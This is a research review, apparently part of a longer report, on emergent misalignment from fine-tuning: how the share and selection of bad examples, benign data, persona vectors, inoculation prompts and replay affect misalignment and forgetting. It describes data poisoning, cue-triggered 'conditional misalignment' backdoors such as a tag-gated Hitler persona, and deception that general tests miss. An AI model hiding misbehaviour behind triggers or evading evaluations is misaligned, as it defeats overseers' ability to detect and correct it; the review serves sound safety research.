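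In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) varied the number of bad examples while keeping their share of the data at 100%. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice from Wang and colleagues' data. About 45% of the model's answers to the 44 questions were then misaligned. Fine-tuning on a random 5% of the advice, or 295 examples, made the model at least as misaligned as fine-tuning on the full set.

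About 300 bad examples had the full effect on their own, while in GPT-4o the same number had no visible effect when mixed with 5,700 good ones. The comparison is imperfect because the models, subjects and judges differ. But it suggests that good examples actively suppress the misalignment, and that without them, keeping the number of bad examples small does not prevent it.

The number of training steps also matters. A random 1% of the bad advice, or 59 examples, was too little to cause substantial misalignment in one pass. At 16 examples per step, that pass took about four steps, and the learning rate was still rising. When the team repeated small subsets for as many steps as the full run, the most influential 1% produced most of the full run's misalignment, while the least influential 1% had almost no effect.

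Paulo and colleagues ranked the examples using *training data attribution*, which estimates how much each example contributed to a behaviour. One version compares the change in weights that training on an example would cause with the change that would make misaligned answers more likely. Training on different selections of 5% of the advice gave misalignment rates from about 20% to 60%. Two mixtures with the same share and number of bad answers could therefore produce quite different models.

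It is hard to tell by reading which examples matter most. The most influential ones tended to be overconfident and clearly wrong, but selecting examples for these qualities worked less well than using the attribution scores. The ranking also depended on the model. Rankings from different models usually correlated at 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice, and some correlations were negative for career and education advice. Rankings from different seeds of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85.

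### Adding benign data from other subjects

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, kept the number of bad examples at 5,400 and added benign ones, which were answers to harmless requests on a wide range of subjects. In Wang and colleagues' mixtures, the good answers were on the same subject as the bad ones. The results below are for Qwen2.5-7B, and each figure comes from one run. The middle columns show misaligned answers to general questions after training on bad legal, medical or security advice, and the last column shows misaligned answers to medical questions.

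| Benign examples added | Bad share of the total | Legal | Medical | Security | On medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 25.3% | 19.8% | 26.3% | 51.7% |
| 54 | 99% | 12.4% | 12.7% | 13.9% | 51.6% |
| 270 | 95% | 2.3% | 4.4% | 1.4% | 52.0% |
| 1,080 | 83% | 0.7% | 3.1% | 0.6% | 51.3% |
| 2,700 | 67% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 50.8% |

54 benign examples removed between a third and a half of the general misalignment, and 270 removed most of it, but the model kept giving bad medical advice at the same rate. The ideal model in the theory section would do roughly the same. General questions resemble the benign prompts, so they elicit benign answers even when those are only 5% of the data, while medical questions resemble the prompts paired with bad advice and so elicit bad answers.

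A threshold share of bad answers is hard to interpret without a description of the other data. GPT-4o became misaligned with 25% bad health advice when the rest was good health advice, while Qwen2.5-7B was almost free of general misalignment with 95% bad legal advice when the rest was varied. These are different models, but Kaczér and colleagues also report that their general data limited misalignment better than the same-subject data in Wang and colleagues' sweep. Dubiński and colleagues showed that a model with low misalignment scores on general questions can still become misaligned again when a prompt resembles the bad data.

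The larger Qwen2.5-32B needed more benign data. With bad medical advice, 54 benign examples lowered its general misalignment from 35.4% to 26.8%, and 270 lowered it to 11.3%. In the smaller model, the added data also made more answers incoherent. With 1,080 benign examples, the incoherence rate after training on bad legal advice rose from 22.7% to 33.4%. Replacing the benign answers with the original model's own answers to the same prompts kept the rate below 17%.

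They also tried choosing the benign examples that would help most. For each one they calculated

(average loss of misaligned models − loss of the aligned model) / (loss of the aligned model + ε),

where ε is a small constant that stops very low losses from dominating. A high score means that a misaligned model would find the benign answer much less likely than an aligned one would. Many of the top examples were refusals, which made the model less coherent on general questions, so the team removed them. With 270 selected examples, Qwen2.5-7B's general misalignment after bad medical advice was 1.5%, compared with 4.4% for random examples. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the selection helped for medical advice but was slightly worse than random for legal and security advice.

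In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on unpopular aesthetic preferences. This data is closer to a stylistic corpus, and although the preferences are harmless in themselves, training on them caused broad misalignment. The team then mixed in either general benign instructions or the model's statements about itself, at shares from 1% to 33% of the training data. The model's statements about itself reduced misalignment more than the benign instructions did. When the team combined these statements with inoculation prompting, the model kept the unusual tastes with negligible misalignment. The content of the added data may therefore matter as much as its share when a developer wants to give a model a character's tastes without changing its values.

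### Undoing the misalignment afterwards

Good examples are especially effective when they come last. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and retrained it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each (140 in total, though they report 120), 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. The good examples made up only about 2% of all the fine-tuning data. Retraining on correct health advice instead left 0.5% of answers misaligned, but that model was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not returned to their original levels after 180 steps.

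The result holds for other models. Tagade and colleagues retrained their misaligned GPT-4.1 on 2,000 examples of correct financial advice, correct medical advice, general knowledge questions or a task in which the model identified its own writing. Its average misalignment, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08. The original model scored 0.03. All four kinds of data also reduced misalignment in two open models, though by different amounts. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) made models misaligned by training them on bad examples from 12 combinations of subject and task, such as financial tutoring or medical summaries. Good examples from almost any combination brought misalignment close to zero, whichever combination had caused it.

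Counting examples can make the reversal look easier than it is. Rao and colleagues found that their safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, so the safe answers made up a larger share of the training text than of the examples.

Training on the good data first is less reliable. In Tagade and colleagues' experiments, training Qwen2.5-32B on correct financial or medical advice made it more misaligned when they later trained it on risky financial advice. The same two datasets had been the most effective at reversing misalignment in that model. The share of bad answers in the training data doesn't capture this effect of order.

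### Scoring examples by persona before training

Counting bad answers gives each one equal weight as evidence of a persona. Persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, can measure how strongly each example expresses the persona. The method needs only a plain-language description of the trait being measured, according to the 2025 textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

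To make an "evil" vector, researchers have a model answer N questions twice, once with a system prompt that asks for evil answers and once with one that asks for helpful answers. They average the activations at one layer over the tokens of each answer and take the difference:

v = (1/N)·Σ h₊(qᵢ) − (1/N)·Σ h₋(qᵢ).

Here h₊(qᵢ) is the average activation for the evil answer to question i, and h₋(qᵢ) is the average for the helpful one. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, describe how to score a training example with this vector. If x is the prompt, y the training answer and y′ the answer the model would give by itself, the *projection difference* is

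v·[a(x, y) − a(x, y′)],

where a is the activation at the same layer. If the training answer scores 3.0 along the vector and the model's own answer scores 0.5, the difference is 2.5. If the model's own answer already scores 2.9, the difference is 0.1 and the example should change the model little. A cheaper version leaves out the model's own answer. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 142 seconds for the projection difference and almost 20 minutes for a standard attribution method.

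The average of these scores across a training set may be a better measure than the plain mixture share. If a model responds to that average, a 10% share of examples with a difference of 2.5 should have about the same effect as a 50% share with a difference of 0.5. Kowal and colleagues did not test this, but they showed that the strength of the examples matters. They started with sets of half good and half bad examples, ranked the examples by several methods and retrained models on the highest-scoring ones. Training on only the top 10–20% could make a model much more evil than training on the whole set. With insecure code, the evil score rose about tenfold from near 1%.

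They also tested OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which about 2–3% is toxic. Training Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67, and its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of examples rated least evil by the method that needs less compute gave the same benchmark score and an evil score of 0.8. Part of the reduction in the evil score could come from using less data, since the score rose as they trained on more of it.

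Persona scores work less well when the bad examples don't resemble the trait. In Kowal and colleagues' tests, the method that needs less computation sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples in a set of flawed mathematics answers, because mathematical mistakes don't resemble the evil trait. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes a similar problem with two kinds of training text that taught Qwen3.6-27B the same false facts. Of eight persona vectors, only the one for sycophancy separated the two kinds of text on all seven facts. Scoring also can't flag a trait that nobody thought to include. These problems should be smaller for a pirate's dialogue or forum slang, where the developer knows the persona and nearly every sentence shows it.

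Researchers can also use persona vectors during training, a method called *preventive steering*. They add the evil vector to the model's activations while it trains on bad answers, so that the weights shift less in that direction, and remove the vector after training. Kaczér and colleagues found that this lowered Qwen2.5-7B's general misalignment after training on bad medical advice from 19.8% to 0.2%. But its bad answers to medical questions also fell, from 51.7% to 29.7%, whereas mixing in benign data had left them unchanged. If the same holds for style, a developer who wants to keep a persona in only one setting would do better to mix in benign data than to use preventive steering.

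### What a single misalignment rate leaves out

Most of these experiments reduce a model's behaviour to one rate. In November 2026, Domingues and colleagues published EMERGE, a benchmark that measures eight behaviours separately: toxic abuse, hostility to humans, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy. It has 3,202 test items, and each behaviour has its own rubric. If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, the shift is

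Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r).

For example, a rise from 10% to 28% gives a shift of 0.2, meaning the behaviour has moved a fifth of the way to its maximum.

The team fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets each and compared the shifts in their behaviour with their misalignment rate on eight widely used general questions. That rate tracked the average shift fairly well (rank correlation 0.84) but poorly predicted which behaviours had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, the largest difference on a single behaviour was typically 0.28, four times what resampling the test items would produce. Deception accounted for most of the large differences. Models trained on one mathematics dataset had a misalignment rate of zero on the eight questions, but their average shift in deception was 0.31.

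Domingues and colleagues did not vary the share of bad answers, but their results make the thresholds in the earlier sweeps harder to interpret. A model that scores zero on general questions may already have become more deceptive. If each behaviour changes at a different share of bad answers, one dataset could have eight thresholds, one for each behaviour.

A model's misalignment rate can also rise because the model has become less capable. For behaviours such as hallucination, the judge compares each answer with a known correct one, so a model that has forgotten facts scores worse even if its character is unchanged. This may account for part of Ministral-3-14B's average shift of 0.57. Models trained on the same prompts with good answers, as a check for side effects of fine-tuning itself, showed almost no shift.

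## Leakage experiments: when a trained persona appears on unrelated prompts

Researchers can detect a gated persona by asking each question twice, once plainly and once with details that resemble the training data. Dubiński and colleagues tested several mixtures this way. They use the term *conditional misalignment* for broad misbehaviour that appears only when the prompt contains these details.

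### Poisoned recipes and sea-themed questions

In the recipe experiment described earlier, the team fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on datasets in which 10, 20 or 30% of the recipes were poisonous fish or seafood dishes. They then asked the models eight general questions and a sea-themed version of each. For example, "How do I make a quick buck?" became a question about making a quick buck in the maritime industry.

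At a 20% share, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when asked about boredom on a fishing trip, 4.3% when asked about maritime money and 1.4% when asked about guests for a seafood dinner. The team selected these three examples from the eight questions, and with 100 samples per question, even the highest rate represents about nine misaligned answers. None of the three questions asks for a recipe, so the cue brought out misbehaviour beyond poisoned food.

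The paper is inconsistent about whether this behaviour was confined to sea-themed prompts. Its main text reports no misaligned answers to plain questions at any share of poisonous recipes, but its appendix describes some, mainly from GPT-4.1. These answers became more common as the share grew, and GPT-4.1 already gave them to several plain questions at a 10% share.

### Insecure code mixed with ordinary chat

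Dubiński and colleagues mixed two very different sources, insecure code and ordinary chat. The chat prompts came from a public set of requests for help, and GPT-4.1 wrote the answers. The team asked the eight general questions with no system prompt, then with one that told the model to put its answer inside a Python string. Each figure below averages all eight questions over three training runs.

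| Model | Plain questions, at any share of code up to 90% | Code-like prompt, 20% code | Code-like prompt, 90% code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

GPT-4o looked almost perfectly aligned on plain questions even when 90% of its training examples were insecure code. With the code-like prompt, more than a fifth of its answers were misaligned when insecure code made up 20% of the examples, and raising that share to 90% increased the misalignment rate by less than three percentage points.

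The Bayes baseline from the theory section can account for this pattern. Suppose the code-like prompt is 32 times as typical of the code data as of the chat data, and that the insecure coder gives misaligned answers to a quarter of such questions. At a 20% share of insecure code, the model should treat the prompt as coming from the code data 89% of the time, for a misalignment rate of 22%. At a 90% share, it should do so almost always, for a rate of 25%. This match is not evidence for the baseline, because two adjustable numbers can fit any two such results. But the same numbers predict a rate of about 16% at a 5% share, which researchers could check. According to the paper's abstract, models trained on 5% insecure code were still misaligned when asked to format their answers as Python strings, but the abstract gives no rate.

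Other code-like prompts also raised GPT-4o's misalignment. Putting the question inside a web application template or a Python variable to fill in had the largest effect. A note that the user was a professional Python programmer had a smaller one. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern with insecure code and with bad security advice. For the security advice, the cue was a request to explain the answer as if to a complete beginner, which few testers would think to try.

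Some individual questions show unusual patterns that disappear in the average over all eight. When a user offered to grant GPT-4o one wish, its misalignment rate under the code-like prompt was highest at a middle share of code and fell as the share rose further. The team trained six models at each of 20, 50 and 90% code, and the 95% confidence intervals at the peak and the trough did not overlap. On some other questions, misalignment appeared abruptly above a certain share. The baseline predicts neither pattern. The decline might occur because models trained mostly on code tend to reply with code. Wang and colleagues noticed this tendency in their own code models, and their judge did not count such replies as misaligned.

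### Benign training afterwards

Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o first on insecure code alone and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 of the chat examples. After 10,000 chat examples, its misalignment rate was close to zero on plain questions and 0.41% with the code-like prompt. Two of the eight questions accounted for most of the remaining misalignment. The pattern was the same for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and for a run that used a different public set of instructions in the second, benign stage.

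The team emphasises that the conditional misalignment survived, but the size of the reduction is just as important. The insecure code set has 6,000 examples, which made up 37.5% of all the fine-tuning data in the longest run. Judging by the runs at 20% and 90%, a shuffled mixture with that share should give a rate between 22% and 25%. Putting the benign data last therefore reduced the conditional misalignment roughly fiftyfold compared with shuffling the data at nearly the same share of insecure code.

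Reinforcement learning can leave more of the misalignment in place. Dubiński and colleagues cite an experiment in which models learned to cheat on coding tasks and then went through safety training on chat-style prompts. The training removed their misalignment in chats, but up to 70% of the misalignment remained on some tests where the models acted as agents.

### Does the rest of the mixture decide whether a persona is gated?

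In the OpenAI sweep from the previous section, which mixed insecure code with secure code, GPT-4o became mildly misaligned on ordinary questions when 75% of the code was insecure. When chat data replaced the secure code, its misalignment rate on those questions stayed below 0.4% even with 90% insecure code. The benign data may determine whether a persona is gated to certain prompts or general. Chat examples may teach the model to behave well in conversation, which secure code would not do.

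The two experiments also differed in other ways:

| | Wang and colleagues | Dubiński and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Benign part | Secure code | Chat |
| Test questions | 44 | 8 |
| Misaligned answers | 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of malice | Alignment score below 30 out of 100 |
| Examples per training step | 64 | 4 |
| Learning-rate multiplier | 0.2 | 2 |

Some of these differences make the contrast more striking. OpenAI's judge was stricter, so it should have found less misalignment, but it found more. The persona hardly appeared on plain questions, even though smaller steps at a higher learning rate should have taught it more thoroughly. Other differences could explain part of the gap. Many of the 44 questions are about health and unethical ways to get ahead, which may draw out bad answers that the eight questions miss. More training steps may also give a model time to learn what separates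 the two sources, which is harder to learn in the theory section's toy model. Settling the question would require an experiment that changes only the benign part.

The recipe experiment suggests that a model can learn to gate a persona only if the prompts in the two parts of the mixture differ, and that the subject of the benign data matters only because it affects that difference. Both parts of the recipe mixture were about cooking, but GPT-4o still learned a gate because the name of the dish predicted whether the answer would include poison. The OpenAI sweep paired secure and insecure answers with the same pool of coding requests, so nothing in a request predicted which kind would follow.

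A model can learn to show a trained persona only when a cue is present, even if its training data contains no benign examples. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned three open models on only bad medical advice. Each training prompt ended with an instruction to answer between a start tag and an end tag. When the test questions included the same instruction, 12.2 to 22.8% of answers were misaligned, similar to the 9.5 to 23.5% for models trained without tags. Without the instruction, the rate was 0 to 1%. Adding 423 good medical answers to the training data, about a quarter of the resulting set, made almost no difference.

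This result weakens the claim that the rest of the mixture creates the gate. Each model had probably learned how to answer untagged prompts during its earlier chat training. Fine-tuning could then lower the loss simply by tying the bad advice to an instruction that appeared in every training prompt and almost nowhere else.

The gates Saxena found were weaker in other subjects. After training on risky financial advice, 6–16% of answers were misaligned even without the instruction, compared with 1–3% after training on dangerous sports advice. Every rate for these two subjects is a multiple of 1.25%, which suggests only 80 answers per condition, so the smaller differences may be noise. The gates also responded to the instruction's meaning, not just its exact wording. When the instruction about tags was reworded, Qwen2.5-14B still gave misaligned answers 10–11% of the time, about half the original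 21.8%. In another run, the training prompts asked for answers that began with "it looks like a duck", but asking for "it quacks like a duck" triggered misalignment at least as well.

Both benign data and cues can therefore limit a persona to certain prompts. This implies that a developer who wants a pirate's voice in every answer should pair the pirate answers with the same kinds of prompts as the ordinary data. If every pirate example begins with a greeting to the captain, the model may learn to use the voice only after that greeting. These experiments measured harmful answers rather than voice, so applying their results to style is an inference.

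### Benign data has to cover the right prompts

Benign data limits leakage only on prompts that resemble it. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on answers that were appropriate in their original context. One set, for example, advised researchers to keep and share their data. The team then asked similar questions about private data, such as what a mobile app should do with its users' records. Training raised the share of misaligned answers to these questions from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%. Training on advice about selecting farm animals by sex had a larger effect on questions about treating men and women fairly, where misalignment reached 29 to 51%.

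They then tried to prevent the privacy problem by adding benign data to the 1,000 research examples. Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably help, even though 4,000 reduced the research data to 20% of the mixture. Adding just 50 good answers to privacy questions brought misalignment back to its original level, with the research data still at 95%. These 50 examples came from the same generator as the test questions, so they may have worked unusually well. Even so, the research data's share of the mixture is a poor guide to leakage unless one knows which prompts the other examples cover.

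The team traced the leakage to the models' internal activations. Before training, the research questions and the privacy questions produced very similar activations, probably because they had a similar structure. A weight change that alters the response to one therefore tends to alter the response to the other. To test this, the team subtracted the average activation for the privacy questions from the activations of the training prompts during fine-tuning, and did the same for the other subjects. In most cases, this substantially reduced misalignment. The models still learned most of the training data. Averaged over all models, their loss on it fell from 3.99 to 1.32, compared with 0.94 after normal fine-tuning.

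General tests would not have caught the problem. Bakman and colleagues found misalignment rates of at most 2% on the eight questions that Dubiński and colleagues also used.

### A historical persona taught by 3% of the examples

*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley et al., 2025) gives the clearest case of a model learning a whole character from a small share of its fine-tuning data. The dataset includes 90 questions whose answers match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, but each answer is harmless by itself. All 90 questions ask for the answer between special tags. The other 3,000 examples contain ordinary instructions and school mathematics, so the persona makes up 2.9% of the data.

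After seven passes over this data, GPT-4.1 normally called itself ChatGPT and behaved well, but it took on the persona when a question asked for the tags. In tests by Dubiński and colleagues, models trained this way gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time with the tags, and 11% of their answers to the eight general questions were misaligned, so the ninety biographical answers had changed some of the assistant's values as well as its identity.

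Two factors besides the share help explain this. The answers all point to one person whom the model had already learned a lot about in pretraining, so fine-tuning had to teach it only when to play him. The same number of answers about an invented character might produce a much weaker persona, because the model would have to learn the character too. The model also trained on each persona example seven times.

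An attempt to suppress this persona made its cues harder to predict. In a form of inoculation prompting, Dubiński and colleagues trained ten more models with a system prompt that told them to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Most of these models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, even with the tags, but nearly always did with the training prompt. Some also did so when the system prompt told them never to adopt unexpected characters. With a different inoculation prompt, only close paraphrases brought the persona back, so the results of one such experiment don't reliably predict those of another.

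For models trained on insecure code that users had asked for, inoculation is also less complete than it first appeared. When Dubiński and colleagues framed the general questions as material for a class, as many of the training prompts had done, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o.

Developers assemble real training sets from separate collections, each with its own formatting and phrasing, so the sets contain many accidental cues of this kind. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) report in *Chunky Post-Training* that leading commercial models and the open model Tülu 3 have picked up unintended behaviours in this way, such as rejecting true statements posed in a particular question format.

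### Leakage follows the kind of request more than the subject

When a persona leaks, it is more likely to appear on some prompts than others. Askin and colleagues tested each misaligned model on all 12 combinations of three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarising).

Misalignment spread more strongly to the same task in another subject than to another task in the same subject. A model trained on bad tutoring, for example, tutored badly in every subject, while a model trained on bad critiques gave far fewer misaligned answers to tutoring prompts. Misalignment also spread strongly between advice and tutoring, possibly because both involve telling the user what to do. The same pattern appeared in a small model trained from scratch on an artificial language, which allowed direct control over the similarity of tasks and subjects.

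The prompt also limits what a judge can detect. An open question about a risky investment leaves room for a plausible but harmful answer, whereas a request to summarise a mathematical passage leaves very little. Askin and colleagues had a model rate, from each prompt alone, how much room it left for such an answer, and prompts with higher ratings later produced more misaligned answers. The prompt would not limit a persona's voice in the same way, since a summary can sound like a pirate as easily as advice can. But if the voice also depends on the type of task, a model trained on a pirate's conversations may chat like a pirate about anything and still write plain summaries.

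### Predicting leakage from the rate on training subjects

The straight line that Mukherjee and colleagues found makes it possible to estimate leakage from the expression rate on the training subject. The *probit* of a rate is the position on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the centre, that has that fraction of the area to its left. A rate of 50% has a probit of 0, 10% has −1.28, and 90% has +1.28. If p_in is the expression rate on the training subject and p_out the rate on another subject, the rule is

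probit(p_out) = α + β·probit(p_in).

The intercept α determines the persona's rate on other subjects when its rate on the training subject is 50%. The slope β is how much the probit of the rate on other subjects changes for each unit of change in the probit on the training subject. In a simple model, each answer has a score with random, bell-shaped variation, and the persona appears whenever the score is above zero. If training raises the average score on repair questions by 0.8 for every 1.0 on medical questions, the probits of the two rates fall on a line with a slope of 0.8.

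The table uses an illustrative intercept of −0.6 and two different slopes:

| Rate on the training subject | Rate elsewhere, slope 0.8 | Rate elsewhere, slope 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 13% |
| 50% | 27% | 27% |
| 90% | 66% | 47% |

With the same intercept, a shallower slope reduces leakage if the model shows the persona in more than half its answers on the training subject, and increases leakage if it shows the persona in fewer than half.

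The team trained five models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, to give either unsafe or sycophantic answers. They varied the learning rate by a factor of a million and, on one model, also the number of passes, the batch size and other settings. When training could change every layer, the runs for each pair of subjects fell close to one line across different models. For unsafe medical advice leaking into answers about do-it-yourself repairs, the line explained 97% of the variation. Low-rank adapters and stronger regularisation hardly changed the slope. They reduced leakage mainly by making the model learn less of the persona.

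A line fits more easily when the runs range from a nearly unchanged model to a thoroughly unsafe one, so predicting results for a new model is a stricter test. The team fitted each line to four models and used it to predict the fifth. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both personas. The median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe answers. In 7 of 50 tests on unsafe answers, the line did worse than guessing the new model's own average.

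OLMo-3-7B was the clearest exception. After training on dangerous sports advice, its slope for leakage into medical questions was 0.16, while the other models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66. A developer using a new model would therefore need to measure a few runs before trusting the line.

The rates also depend heavily on the judge. The team re-scored 547,156 answers with the stricter rules that most studies of emergent misalignment use, and the fraction labelled unsafe fell from 25.4% to 4.3%. The points still lay close to a line, so the relationship seems more robust than any single rate.

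### Which layers the training changes

The slope for unsafe answers depended on which layers were trained. Mukherjee and colleagues updated three consecutive layers at a time and froze the others. For medical advice leaking into repairs, the slope was 0.63 when they trained the three layers nearest the input and 0.37 for the three nearest the output. Training later layers gave a shallower slope in 48 of 50 comparisons across models and subjects.

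The practical benefit depends on how strongly the model has learned the persona, as the table of slopes suggests. The team paired runs that had nearly the same rate of unsafe answers on the training subject but had updated different layers. Across all pairs, training the last layers lowered the rate on other subjects by a median of only 2 percentage points. Among pairs in which at least half the answers on the training subject were unsafe, the median reduction was 28 points.

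Nobody yet knows why the position of the layers matters, though early layers may handle features that many subjects share. But when the team pushed the model's activations towards the unsafe persona without any training, the middle layers had the strongest effect and the slope showed no clear trend with depth. The layers where a persona is easiest to bring out are evidently not the ones where training spreads it most. The team also found steeper slopes for early layers when they trained a model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, so the trend isn't limited to personas.

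### Why sycophancy leaked almost completely

Sycophancy appeared on other subjects at about the same rate as on the training subject, whichever layers the team trained. A model that flattered users in 60% of its answers about law did so in about 60% of its answers about finance, sport or security. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that the model responds to the other subjects as if they were in its training data.

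The design of the prompts may explain this. In the published examples of sycophancy training, a user introduces himself and states a dangerous belief, and the assistant agrees. All the sycophancy prompts come from one source, so those on other subjects probably have the same form. The unsafe persona's training questions, however, came from an existing dataset, while a language model wrote most of the questions on other subjects. If the form of a request matters more than its subject, as Askin and colleagues found, the sycophancy tests changed the less important feature, the subject. Testing the same models with users who state no opinion would show whether the flattery depends on a stated opinion.

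### The line has not been tested across mixture shares

Mukherjee and colleagues varied the size of the training set from 2,048 to 6,144 examples, but every example showed the persona, so the mixture share was always 100%. The line therefore shows how leakage changes as a model learns more of a persona, and it may not hold when the set includes benign data.

A single line probably would not hold for all mixtures. In the experiments by Kaczér and colleagues in the previous section, benign examples from other subjects barely changed the rate of bad medical answers. If one line held for all mixtures, the rate on general questions should also have stayed the same. Instead, its probit fell from −0.85 with no benign examples to −1.71 when they were 5% of the data and −2.58 when they were 33%. Changing the learning rate moves a model along its line, but benign data from other subjects appears to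 lower the whole line. Benign data on the training subject, with the same kinds of prompts, might only move the model along its line, because it would also reduce the persona on that subject.

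## Replay experiments: how much ordinary text preserves general ability

Benign data can keep a persona out of unrelated conversations, and ordinary text used as replay also limits forgetting. The amount developers need depends on what they want to preserve. A 1% share prevents most of the increase in a small model's loss on web text, but even 30% does not fully preserve a chat model's ability to follow instructions.

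### A law for forgetting

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured forgetting in about 1,500 fine-tuning runs. They pretrained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights on web text, then fine-tuned each on 12 domains from the Pile, one at a time. The fine-tuning sets had between 300,000 and 30 million tokens, and fresh web text made up 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1 or 5% of the mixture. From each run, the team kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out text from the target domain. Their law for the loss on web text after fine-tuning is

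L_pt = L0 + A·D^β / ((1 + B·p)·N)^α + E.

L0 is the loss on web text before fine-tuning, D is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, N is the number of weights, and p is the replay share. The constants A, β, α and B are fitted to each domain. A sets the scale of forgetting, β how fast it grows with fine-tuning data, α how fast it shrinks with model size, and B how much replay reduces it. In the formula, replay has the same effect as adding weights. If B is 544, a 1% replay share reduces forgetting as much as making the model 6.4 times larger.

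E is a small increase in loss that replay does not remove, and it is 0.05 or 0.06 in nearly every domain. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate. Pretraining ended at a very low rate, and fine-tuning at a higher one undoes some of the benefit of that low rate, even if all the fine-tuning text is web text.

Replay multiplies the middle term by (1 + B·p)^(−α). For arXiv papers, with B = 544 and α = 0.74, a 1% share gives 6.44^(−0.74) = 0.25, so the forgetting term falls by 75%. For synthetic mathematics problems, with B = 9,135 and the same α, it falls by 96%. The same calculation for two other domains and shares gives:

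| Fine-tuning text | B | α | Fall at 0.1% replay | At 1% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 287 | 0.53 | 13% | 51% | 76% |
| arXiv papers | 544 | 0.74 | 27% | 75% | 92% |
| Company emails | 1,560 | 0.46 | 35% | 73% | 87% |
| Synthetic mathematics | 9,135 | 0.74 | 82% | 96% | 99% |

These percentages leave out E, which matters for the larger models. With 30 million tokens of arXiv papers, the constants imply that 1% replay reduces the rise in web-text loss from 0.68 to 0.22 for the smallest model and from 0.11 to 0.07 for the largest. E accounts for most of that 0.07.

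The law's average error was 0.49% of the loss. When the team fitted it only to models with up to 334 million weights and sets of up to 3 million tokens, its average error on larger models and sets was 0.83%. These errors are small, but if the loss on web text is about 3, an error of 0.49% is 0.015. That is more than the forgetting term for the largest arXiv model with 1% replay, so the law is of little use for predicting small differences between replay shares in that model.

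Replay at these shares hardly changed the loss on the target text, although the models took more steps to reach their best point. It also required little text, and in one run with a 1% share, the model had seen only about 600,000 tokens of web text when it reached that point. A very small pool of replay text can still be a problem in long runs. The smallest model overfitted when it repeated the same few web tokens many times, and its loss on other web text rose.

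### Text unlike the pretraining data

Bethune and colleagues found that fine-tuning on text unlike the pretraining data caused the most forgetting and benefited most from replay. A likely reason is that fine-tuning on Wikipedia already works partly as replay. Its articles resemble much of the web, so a weight change that would badly damage the model's predictions of web text would usually damage its predictions of Wikipedia too. Synthetic mathematics problems contain little ordinary prose, so the loss on them hardly constrains the rest of the model's knowledge unless a small amount of web text is mixed in.

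B is only a rough measure of distance from the pretraining data. OpenWebText2, a collection of web pages, has a B of 1,544, nearly three times that of arXiv papers. But its α is only 0.32, so 1% replay reduces its forgetting term by 59%, which is less than the reduction for arXiv.

An extreme-style corpus probably falls between Wikipedia and the mathematics problems. A pirate's dialogue or a collection of 4chan posts has unusual vocabulary and formatting but still uses a lot of ordinary English. If the pattern holds, such text would cause more forgetting than Wikipedia, and the first 1% of replay would remove much of it. This is an extrapolation, because none of the 12 domains has one strongly marked persona. Most persona corpora are also small, which reduces forgetting. With arXiv's β of 0.30, a corpus a hundredth the size causes about a quarter of the forgetting.

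These experiments have limits that matter more for personas than for specialised knowledge. The models were small and trained only on raw text, with no chat training, and the team measured forgetting by loss alone. Web pages contain few examples of a modern assistant answering a user, so a chat model could keep a low loss on them while completely losing the default assistant's manner.

### Instruction following after fine-tuning on documents

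A test on a chat model suggests that preserving its trained behaviour takes much more replay. In *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on internal company documents, aiming for a model that knew about the company and still behaved as an assistant. The replay data consisted of prompts from the Tulu 3 collection with answers from the original Qwen3-8B.

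| Model | Questions about the company | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Documents only | 43% | 45% |
| 70% documents, 30% chat replay | 36% | 79% |
| The 70/30 model after distillation | 41% | 83% |

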